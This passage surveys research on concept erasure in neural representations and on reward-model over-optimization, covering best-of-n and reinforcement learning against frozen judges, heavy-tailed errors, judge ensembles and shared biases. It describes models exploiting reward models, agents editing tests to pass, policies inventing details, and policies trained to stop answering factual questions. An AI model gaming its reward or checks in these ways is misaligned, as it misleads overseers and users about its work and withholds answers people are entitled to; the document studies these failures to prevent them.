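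An attribute is protected from every possible classifier only if the vector is statistically independent of it. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that achieving this without damaging the rest of the vector is intractable in general, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the vector could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and they suspect that erasing it would be at least as hard as decoding it.

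In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) try to make the vector independent of the attribute by minimizing a quantity called HSIC. It measures how strongly functions of the vector can covary with functions of the attribute, across a broad family of smooth functions. With a suitable family, HSIC is zero only if the vector and the attribute are independent. Their method, Obliviator, trains a small network to lower HSIC while preserving other information, transforms the result to make useful information easier to keep, and repeats both steps.

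Akbari and colleagues checked the erased vectors with ten fresh nonlinear probes (three neural networks and seven support vector machines) and reported the highest accuracy among them. In their main comparisons with earlier methods, Obliviator reduced this accuracy to about chance on three datasets, while the best earlier method left it 8 to 14 percentage points above chance.

The loss in task accuracy depended on how strongly the attribute correlated with the task. In one experiment, they erased race from representations of tweets until the probes were right only 55% of the time, then measured how well a classifier could still predict sentiment. The first column of the table gives the percentage of happy tweets that were in African-American English. The percentages for happy and sad tweets added up to 100, so if 80% of happy tweets were in African-American English, 20% of sad ones were.

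| Share of happy tweets | Sentiment accuracy before erasure | Sentiment accuracy after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

Akbari and colleagues attribute the greater damage to skewed samples, which bias the estimate of the dependence between race and the representation. Sentiment also predicts race in the skewed data, so erasing everything that predicts race must also erase some information about sentiment.

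Another of their experiments shows how a fresh judge can fail to find information that is still there. They replaced Obliviator's repeated steps with one larger network. Neural network probes then predicted the attribute no better than chance, but an SVM recovered it with about 80% accuracy. After they reduced the number of dimensions in the vectors, the neural networks did about as well as the SVM, which shows that the attribute had remained in a form the networks had failed to learn.

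In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder to produce an erased vector and a decoder to reconstruct the original from that vector and the true value of the attribute. Training lowers both the reconstruction error and the statistical dependence between the erased vector and the attribute, measured by HSIC. They prove that in the ideal case, where the reconstruction is perfect and the erased vector is independent of the attribute, no classifier can recover the attribute from the erased vector. In that case, the erased vector also keeps as much of the original information as any vector independent of the attribute could.

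The proof assumes that everything else in the representation was already independent of the attribute. Training on a finite sample may also fail to reach perfect reconstruction or independence, so the evidence for real networks still comes from probes.

On BERT biographies, always guessing the more common gender is right 53.7% of the time. When gender accuracy was reduced to about 56%, profession accuracy was about 74% with the new method, about 61% with Obliviator using profession labels during erasure, and about 56% with Obliviator not using them. Much of Obliviator's loss in profession accuracy was therefore avoidable. Erasure from a Llama model was less complete, with gender accuracy at about 63% and profession accuracy at about 81%.

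Simai and colleagues also tested what an attacker could recover by reversing the erasing map. A probe could originally predict toxicity with 86.8% accuracy from a language model's representations of toxic and nontoxic prompts. MiMiC, a method that matches the averages and covariances of the two groups, lowered this to 71.3%. After the researchers reversed MiMiC's map, a fresh probe reached 84.9%. A reversible map cannot destroy information, so the 71.3% partly reflected the limits of the probe. Their own map has no inverse, and accuracy stayed at 77.1%. The prompts' topics alone predicted toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, so lowering accuracy much further would have meant erasing topic information too.

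Their map also made the text unusable when they applied it during generation, replacing the language model's internal vectors with reconstructed ones that had the attribute set to "nontoxic". Perplexity, which rises as the original model gives the text a lower probability, went from 3.44 to 2,807. The same thing happened when they reconstructed the vectors without changing the attribute, so reconstruction errors caused this. A version with a larger erased vector, trained on more positions in each prompt, reduced perplexity to 10.9.

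## Selecting and training text against one reward model

Text is easier to check than an internal vector because people can read it. But studying optimization pressure requires verdicts on many thousands of answers, so Gao and colleagues used a gold judge instead of human readers in their 2022 experiment. Most later work on over-optimization builds on their results.

### How true quality rises and falls

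The gold judge, with 6 billion parameters, compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and then used them as frozen judges. They optimized the answers of a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against one frozen judge at a time, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded the scores from that judge and the gold judge.

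The gold judge's score rose at first and then fell, while the frozen judge's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and the starting score is 0, these curves fit the gold judge's score R:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the frozen judge. α sets the early gain, and β determines how quickly the judge's errors cancel it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it peaks at d = 2, which is 4 nats or about 148 samples. The whole gain is gone at d = 4, which is 16 nats or about 24 million samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

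*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same rise and fall in quality without a separate reward model. The researchers trained language models to summarize posts directly from human preference data and used GPT-4 as the gold judge. With loose limits on KL, quality usually peaked within the first quarter of the training data. The reinforcement learning curve fitted their results, but so did a quadratic in d, so the exact shape remains uncertain.

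Larger frozen judges had smaller values of β, so true quality peaked higher. More training data also helped, but judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference, while training once on 8,000 different ones clearly helped. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started better than the 1.2-billion one and gained less, but its true quality peaked at almost the same KL.

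Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the frozen judge's score at a given KL without measurably raising the gold judge's. In effect, the penalty only stopped the optimization earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also calculated that dividing the run into k equal stages and retraining the judge between them would add βd log k to the final gold score, if α and β stayed the same. They did not test this prediction.

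These curves are averages over many questions, and single questions behave much less regularly. The table shows some of the answers that a 12-million-parameter judge selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Samples n | Selected answer | Frozen judge's score | Gold judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rambling text about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
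| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The usual answer is a sponge, but the gold judge scored the pothole higher. The gold judge can therefore be wrong too, at least on single answers.

### Why selection improves text at all

A language model's answers vary in quality. If a judge's scores correlate even weakly with quality, choosing a high-scoring answer tends to give a better one, although it doesn't change the model itself.

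Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring of 16 answers averages about 2.50. Because quality and error have equal variances, each accounts for half of the average gain, however many answers are sampled. With 16 answers, true quality rises by 1.25 and error adds the other 1.25.

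To calculate the KL divergence, let u be the share of the model's answers that score below a given answer. For an ordinary answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its probability density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is

∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this is about 1.84 nats. The formula is exact in this example because no two answers have the same score. For language models it is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024). For example, if a model can give only two answers, each half the time, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69 nats, for any n.

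### When the even split breaks down

The real share stays constant only if errors are rarely extreme and are unrelated to quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are more common because the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential function of its size.

Suppose the probability that the judge's error exceeds x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. Only one answer in a billion then has an error above 1,000. A policy that produces such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average score by about 15 with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats from the original policy. If it uses answers with errors above one million instead, it can get the same increase by changing one answer in 100,000, with a KL of 0.0003 nats. Average quality hardly changes because almost every answer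 is the same as before. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy-tailed errors, some policy can reach any chosen average score with a KL arbitrarily close to zero. With light-tailed errors, the possible gain shrinks to zero as the KL does.

They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores on text written by a language model were roughly normal, and scores on random text gave no clear evidence of heavy tails. They also searched for the highest-scoring word sequences. The best one they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was very improbable. Using it in 1% of answers would have meant a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.02. They could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so worse exploits may exist.

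Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality do not explain the fall that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in that experiment were related to quality. For example, suppose good answers have scores with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while bad ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.25. If both kinds are normally distributed and equally common, an answer that scores 3 is about three times as likely to be good as bad. At a score of 6, it is about twice as likely to be bad, and at 10 it is almost certainly bad. The judge gives good answers higher scores on average, but its scores for bad answers vary more, so most of the highest-scoring answers are bad.

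*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out how best-of-n sampling affects true quality under several kinds of error, assuming that quality has a maximum.

| Judge's error | True quality as n grows without limit |
|---|---|
| Normal, equally variable for all answers | Approaches the maximum |
| Laplace, with tails that fall exponentially | Levels off above the starting average |
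| Student's t, with heavy tails | Returns to the starting average |
| Normal, most variable for bad answers | Can fall below the starting average |

In simulations of the last case, the largest decline left quality below that of a random choice. Quality also declined at large n in some simulations where the judge ranked most pairs correctly, including one where it ranked 83% of them correctly.

Errors can also grow as text becomes less familiar to the judge. Gui and colleagues used a reward model called Tulu to select the best of n answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, drawing on the same 256 answers per problem throughout. When Tulu was given both the question and the answer, accuracy did not fall significantly as n grew. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was six percentage points lower at n = 256. The missing question was probably not the only cause,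 since accuracy held up when the researchers masked the question but kept the usual message format. The unusual format may also have made the judge less accurate.

### The change in any second judge

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give a formula that covers all of these cases. It applies to the policy that maximizes the frozen judge's average score minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting model. For a given prompt, the average score from any second judge changes by

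Δ = Cov₀( r, w ), where w = e^(s/λ) / E₀[ e^(s/λ) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- s is the frozen judge's score for an answer.
- r is the second judge's score for the same answer. The second judge can be a held-out model, a gold judge or a person.
- λ is the strength of the KL penalty, so a smaller λ means more optimization pressure.
- E₀ and Cov₀ are the average and the covariance over answers from the starting model.
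- w is the factor by which optimization multiplies an answer's probability.

The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by w, so the new average of r is E₀[r·w]. Since w has an original average of 1, subtracting the old average of r, E₀[r], gives E₀[r·w] − E₀[r]·E₀[w], which is the covariance of r and w.

In the earlier example with normal quality and error, the formula gives a change of 2/λ in the score and 1/λ in true quality. At λ = 0.8, these are 2.50 and 1.25, the same as for the best of 16. The KL divergence is 1/λ², or 1.56 nats, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16 sampling. The table shows how close best-of-n comes to the largest possible gain in this example.

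| Samples n | KL (nats) | Gain in score | Gain in true quality | Largest possible gain in score at this KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.60 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.71 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 4.86 |

The formula also explains why true quality rises and then falls. When λ is large, w is close to 1 + (s − E₀[s])/λ, so average r changes by about Cov₀(r, s)/λ. If the judge's scores correlate with quality across ordinary answers, optimizing against them therefore improves quality at first. As λ shrinks, the exponential gives nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring answers. If those answers are bad, quality falls, however accurately the judge scores the rest.

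### Exploits that ordinary samples miss

The formula uses only answers from the starting model, so researchers can estimate the effect of optimization before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that about 1,000 samples per prompt usually gave a stable estimate of the gain in the frozen judge's score, though small values of λ required more.

An estimate can be stable but wrong if the sample misses a rare, high-scoring answer. Suppose one answer in 100,000 exploits the judge and scores 15, while all the others score 0. At λ = 1, optimization multiplies the exploit's probability by about e¹⁵, or 3.3 million, before rescaling, so the exploit makes up 97% of the optimized policy's answers. But 1,000 samples have only a 1% chance of including it, and 10,000 samples have about a 10% chance. If the samples miss it, every sampled score is 0 and so is the estimated change.

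Best-of-n sampling is less exposed to such an exploit, because it can multiply the probability of an answer by at most n. If the exploit appears once in 100,000 answers, the best of 1,000 would be the exploit about 1% of the time. Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. If two judges' rankings differ only in the top fraction δ of answers, the average quality of the answers they select can differ by at most nδ times the range of quality. Because this limit grows with n, good results at one value of n don't guarantee good results at a much larger one.

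Reinforcement learning does not have this limit. If the policy writes an exploit once and gets a high score, the update makes that exploit more likely in the next batch, and repeated updates can turn a very rare strategy into the usual one. *SimHack* (2026) found, in 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems, that how often the starting model exploited the reward was not enough to predict when exploitation would take off. The timing also depended on the training settings and on chance. Exploitation started sooner when the model wrote more answers per problem, and presenting easy problems before hard ones made exploitation worse. The runs averaged about 59,000 answers each. An exploit that appears in one of every 100,000 answers from the starting model would turn up at that rate in about 45% of runs of that length, so chance could easily matter.

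*SimHack* also introduces a simulator that predicts the timing without the full training run, with a median error of 11.3%. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

### Predicting when more samples do harm

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n sampling as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose the scores of correct answers are normally distributed with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of incorrect answers with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. If correct answers have the higher mean but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls. The best incorrect answer catches up at roughly

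n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

In the earlier example with means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.25, n* is about 3,000. If the standard deviation for bad answers is 1.35 instead, n* is 59. A small error in estimating the standard deviation can therefore greatly change the recommended number of samples.

Yano and colleagues tested this theory on 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but with most of the reward models, the scores of incorrect answers often varied more, which is the pattern that leads to harm at large n.

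They also propose a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. After at least 32 samples, the program fits two normal distributions to the scores, assumes the one with the higher mean represents the correct answers, and stops if it has drawn more samples than the estimated n*. With a reward model that was especially prone to exploitation, the rule improved accuracy only on the problem sets where extra samples did harm, and it used far fewer samples. The rule can fail if incorrect answers score higher on average, because it then mistakes them for the correct ones.

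Gui and colleagues use known correct answers instead. They measure the accuracy of the top-scoring answers and subtract the average accuracy of all answers. A negative result means the top-scoring answers are less accurate than randomly chosen ones. They applied this test to 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. The result was negative in only six of the 65 combinations, all in programming. Selecting answers with one 7-billion-parameter reward model lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points compared with picking at random.

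They then chose a limit on n using half the problems and tested it on the other half. Compared with always choosing the best of 32, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points in the six bad combinations and by an average of 0.9 points across all 65. The test predicted very well where a limit would help, but so did the judge's ordinary accuracy at ranking pairs of answers. A measure of how widely the top scores were spread, which can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, did worse than guessing. That measure differs from the rule of Yano and colleagues, but the result is a reason for caution about methods that use only scores.

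The two studies also differ in how common harm appears to be. One likely reason is that the 65 combinations were tested with only 32 answers per prompt, while Yano and colleagues used 10,000. The smaller test would miss harm that first appears at n = 1,000.

Light selection also did little harm in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026). At each step of a task, a selector model chose the most promising of four or eight possible actions. This might have favored shortcuts, such as editing the tests that decide whether the task is complete. A language model checked 2,300 successful attempts and labeled 17 as cheating, including nine with four options per step and four with eight. No setting differed significantly from the results without selection, though the checking model may have missed subtler shortcuts.

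### Selecting more cautiously

Another way to limit harm is to distrust unusually high scores, an approach known as pessimism. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) replaces the KL penalty with one based on the average squared change in the answers' probabilities. Under this penalty, an answer's probability grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, rather than exponentially. In the example with one exploit in 100,000 answers, with a penalty strength of 1, the exploit makes up 0.016% of the new policy's answers, compared with 97% under the KL penalty.

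But this also holds back answers that deserve their high scores. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) therefore adjusts the amount of caution to the distribution of scores, staying closer to ordinary best-of-n sampling when the tail is light and becoming more cautious when it is heavy. This method did better than fixed strategies on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

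In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalize unfamiliar answers. They train a small network on typical answers to reproduce the reward model's internal features. If the network's error on a new answer is large, the answer is probably unlike those it was trained on, so the method subtracts a multiple of the error from the answer's score.

They trained the network on answers to GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and also tested it on two harder problem sets. The table gives the best accuracy at any n up to 512, then the accuracy at n = 512.

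| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked best, which suggests that its scores were misleading there.

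However, familiarity is a rough guide to correctness. In one example, the reward model's first choice among 1,000 answers was a long, wrong solution, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. Yu and colleagues think the penalty probably reacted to the missing answer format. The penalty could still leave a wrong answer in a familiar style ranked high, or push a correct but unusual one down.

### Comparing selection with reinforcement learning

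Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that, at equal KL, best-of-n sampling raised the frozen judge's score much more than two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, or DPO, which trains directly on preferences. On both summarization and safety tasks, best-of-n came close to the largest possible gain at every KL they tested, while the other three methods fell well short despite an extensive search for good training settings. Reaching the highest gains took almost 10,000 samples per prompt, which is far too many for ordinary use. These results measure only the frozen judge's score, so they do not show which method improves true quality more.

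Comparing the methods at equal scores from the frozen judge changes their ranking. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning looked much more alike on this comparison. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two judges' scores, but the true quality of its text eventually peaked higher.

KL counts every change in the policy, including changes that don't affect the judge's score. If a policy starts every answer with a phrase that used to open 1% of them, and changes nothing else, the divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats. Selecting the best of about 270 samples gives the same KL, but the phrase may have no effect on either judge's score. Reinforcement learning can make many such changes, since each update starts from a policy that has already changed. When the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, however, a tiny KL can accompany a huge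 increase in score. A limit on KL is therefore useful for comparing runs of the same method on the same task, but it cannot guarantee that the judge's errors remain small.

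## Checking one reward model with another

Gao and colleagues could measure over-optimization because they had a gold judge. A developer with only human preference data has to rely on a second reward model as a held-out judge. How much of the first judge's error it reveals depends on what the two judges share. They may have learned from the same preferences, and they may also share the same pretraining, the stage in which a network learns from a large body of general text before fine-tuning teaches it to score answers.

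### Twenty-five judges of nearly equal accuracy

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. They pretrained five copies of T5, a language model, from scratch. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of text each copy learned from. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, producing 25 judges. They did this at three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) and for three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without adding unsupported claims.

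On ordinary test data, the choice of seed had little effect on the judges' accuracy. The largest judges of Reddit summaries averaged 71.4% agreement with the human preference, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points across the 25 judges.

The judges differed much more on optimized text. In one test, a judge selected the best of n Reddit summaries, and the other judges then scored its choice. The table gives the average scores for the largest judges.

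| Samples n | Judge that made the selection | Other judges with the same pretraining seed | Judges with a different pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

At n = 64, the selecting judge's score had risen by 2.21. Scores from judges with a different pretraining seed had risen by 1.68, so the selecting judge overstated the gain by 0.53 relative to them. Relative to judges with the same pretraining seed, it overstated the gain by only 0.25. Even 0.53 may be too low, because all 25 judges were trained on the same human preferences and could therefore share errors.

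The judges with different pretraining confirmed about 76% of the gain at every n in the table. The overstatement therefore grew in proportion to the gain, as in the earlier example with normally distributed errors. A small test at n = 4 would have predicted the share confirmed at n = 64.

The judges also disagreed about which summary was best. Given the same 16 summaries, two of the largest judges chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 40% of the time if they did not. Reinforcement learning made the judges' rankings differ more, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

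### Combining the judges

If judges make different errors, a developer can group them into an ensemble and combine their scores, so that an answer cannot win by exploiting only one of them. Eisenstein and colleagues built two kinds of ensemble, each with five judges. A fine-tuning ensemble contained five judges fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy, and a pretraining ensemble contained one judge from each of five separately pretrained copies.

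Before combining the judges' scores, the researchers had to make them comparable. A reward model learns only the differences between answers' scores, so one judge might score every answer to a question ten points higher than another does. The minimum of the two scores would then always come from the lower-scoring judge. To prevent this, the researchers added a small penalty during training that kept the scores of each pair of answers centered near zero.

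A larger T5 reward model served as the gold judge. Answers were selected using the 3-billion-parameter judges and the mean of their scores. The table shows how often the gold judge scored the selected answer higher than one from the starting model.

| Selection by | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble | 87.3% | 80.5% |
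| Pretraining ensemble | 90.0% | 81.6% |

For Reddit summaries, the pretraining ensemble cut the share of losing comparisons from 14.7% to 10.0%. A larger judge can bring a similar improvement. Using five 770-million-parameter judges with different pretraining won 85.0% of comparisons, about the same as using a single 3-billion-parameter judge. Averaging the judges' scores was usually the best way to combine them, or close to it. Taking the lowest score generally did worse.

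Ensembles mattered more under reinforcement learning, which applies more pressure. The next table gives the gold judge's scores for assistant replies after training against the smallest judges. A smaller λ means more pressure.

| Training against | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Pretraining ensemble | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

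The pretraining ensemble tolerated more optimization before quality fell, and quality fell less. It still declined at the weakest penalty.

The gold judge in these comparisons was trained on the same preference data as the frozen judges, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on that data, to compare the answers produced with the largest judges. PaLM 2 also rated the ensembles' results above those of single judges. But its ratings showed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the answers worse, so the T5 gold judge's scores had probably been too high.

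### Faults that every member rewarded

Some faults survived in every ensemble because all its members gave them high scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found them by reading the outputs and then measuring how common each fault became during reinforcement learning:

- **Lists.** About half of the assistant's replies came to contain a list when the policy trained against the pretraining ensemble, and the same happened with three of its five members. In the human preference data, about 8% of replies had this format, among preferred and rejected replies alike.
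- **Length and copying.** Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. People had only slightly preferred longer summaries and those that copied more.
- **Missing numbers.** News summaries became shorter and left out figures. A summary that makes fewer specific claims has fewer chances to contradict the article.

For the news summaries, ensembles helped little, and pretraining ensembles did about as well as fine-tuning ones. The researchers suspect that every judge rewarded the same simple strategy of writing very little.

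They attribute the shared faults to the preference data, which constrain the judges only on answers similar to those in the data. Optimization moves the policy far from those answers, where all the judges may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. When they do, their scores agree, so penalizing disagreement has no effect.

### What averaging can and cannot remove

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that a large ensemble solves the problem under certain conditions. Suppose a developer draws n judges independently from some distribution, such as all possible runs of one training procedure, and optimizes a policy against their mean score. Let r̄ be the average judge over that whole distribution. As n grows, the true quality of the policy's answers approaches the quality that optimizing against r̄ would give. If r̄ equals true quality, the ensemble becomes as good as a gold judge.

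The proof combines two facts:

1. The mean of n independent judges typically differs from r̄ by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so halving this difference takes four times as many judges.
2. If two judges give similar scores to the starting model's answers, optimizing against either one leads to similar true quality. The difference is at most a constant C times the standard deviation of true quality times the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the two judges' scores.

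The constant C can be very large under strong optimization pressure, when λ is small. If all scores lie between −1 and 1, the proof only shows that C is at most e^(2/λ)/λ, which is about 7 at λ = 1 but about 110,000 at λ = 0.2. The actual loss may be far smaller, but the theorem guarantees little when someone optimizes hard against a few judges.

Assuming that r̄ equals true quality is more demanding, because it requires the judges' errors to cancel out on every answer. The longer Reddit summaries and list-filled replies show that the errors do not always cancel. If they share a bias, the theorem still applies, but the policy converges to the one the biased average would produce.

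The theorem also helps to explain why pretraining ensembles did better. Suppose a judge's error has three independent parts, each with a variance of 1. One part is common to all the judges, one comes from the pretraining seed, and one comes from the fine-tuning seed. Averaging then has these effects:

| Judges | Variance of the average error |
|---|---|
| One judge | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Five fine-tunings of one pretrained copy | 1 + 1 + 1/5 = 2.2 |
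| Five judges with different pretraining | 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4 |
| Unlimited fine-tunings of one pretrained copy | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
| Unlimited judges with different pretraining | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 |

In this example, five judges with different pretraining do better than any number of judges fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, but adding more judges does not remove the error they all share.

Measuring how much the judges disagree does not reveal the error they share either. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this with a simple substitution in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Suppose five judges all score a long answer two points above a short one. The long answer may be two points better, or it may be no better and all five judges may overrate it by two points because it is long. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation can tell them apart without other evidence about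 quality.

They also tested a panel of five reward models on school mathematics problems with known answers. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and selecting by the panel's mean score picked a correct one for 10.0% of the test problems. The best single judge, chosen beforehand on other problems, picked a correct one for 7.5%. On average, the panel beat the single judges by 2.8 percentage points. No more elaborate way of combining the scores did measurably better than the mean. However, only 3% of the language model's answers were correct, so the test had little power to detect differences.

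### Judges from different model families

Judges that start from different companies' models should vary more than judges that differ only in a random seed. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show that differences between the starting models can persist through fine-tuning. They asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and had reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer. They compared two models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. Variations of "Love" scored highest with the model built on Google's Gemma, and variations of "Freedom" scored highest with the one built on Meta's Llama.

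To see how much data would remove the difference, the researchers trained their own Llama and Gemma judges in the same way. As the training data grew, the two judges scored words about relationships and words about personal achievement more similarly, but overcoming the difference took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more. Judges built on a third model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

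Even judges from different families can endorse the same bad answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics problems. They based its reward on the probability that a language model assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. When the model being trained was also the judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed during much longer training while the reward kept rising. The model filled its solutions with stock assertions that the answer had to be correct.

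The researchers then averaged the verdicts of four judges: the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy eventually collapsed as before. The ensemble was not fully frozen, since the policy changed during training. Still, the policy found reasoning templates that most of the judges accepted, even though three of the four came from other model families.

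### Two judges that reward different faults

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) instead studied the relationship between a judge and the policy that trains against it. They used Qwen, Llama and OLMo models with 1 to 2 billion parameters as both policies and judges, and only English prompts. The training data for all the judges came from one pool of preference data, with equal numbers of answers from each family. For reinforcement learning, the researchers paired Qwen and Llama policies with Qwen and Llama judges. They gave the Qwen judge less training data so that both judges were 79.8% accurate.

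As the gold score, they averaged two reward models with 8 billion parameters each. They then rescaled every score to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the starting policies' answers, and defined a capture index:

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold score) / (gain in frozen judge's score)

If the frozen judge's score rises by 2 standard deviations and the gold score rises by 1.2, the index is 1 − 1.2/2 = 0.4, meaning that 40% of the gain does not appear in the gold score. An index of 0 means that both scores rose equally, and an index above 1 means that the gold score fell.

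Some of this loss would occur without learned exploitation. The two judges' scores correlated with the gold score at about 0.71. If the scores were jointly normal, selecting answers by a judge's score would raise the gold score by 0.71 standard deviations for each standard deviation gained in the judge's score, which gives an index of 0.29. Best-of-n sampling gave indices close to this, from 0.24 to 0.37 at a KL divergence of 4 nats. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the index was between 0.41 and 0.66. The gold score had mostly leveled off instead of falling, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty.

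To see what the policies had learned, the researchers asked them 300 ordinary factual questions and 300 questions about things that do not exist, such as the provisions of an invented law. A language model from another family classified the replies.

| Policy | Trained against | Capture index | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Not yet trained against a judge | – | 10% | 83% |
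| Llama | Not yet trained against a judge | – | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen judge | 0.41 | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen judge | 0.61 | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama judge | 0.43 | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama judge | 0.66 | 98% | 30% |

Policies trained against the Qwen judge invented details almost every time. Those trained against the Llama judge mostly stopped answering and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. Under the Llama judge, the share of ordinary questions that the Llama policy answered correctly fell from 35% to 2%. Inventing details was already common before training, so the Qwen judge reinforced an existing habit, while the Llama judge introduced the habit of not answering.

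The judges' scores explain the difference. On the starting policies' answers, the Qwen judge scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than an honest admission of uncertainty. The Llama judge did not score invented details higher on the Qwen policy's answers, and it scored them lower than the alternatives after that policy had trained against the Llama judge. So two judges with equal accuracy and the same preference data led policies to opposite faults.

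The policies sometimes agreed with a user's mistaken suggestion before training, and training did not make this noticeably more common. Neither judge scored such answers clearly higher or lower, although the gold judge scored them far lower. Wang and colleagues conclude that optimization increases the faults a judge rewards but tends to leave unchanged those it neither rewards nor penalizes.

### When judge and policy come from the same family

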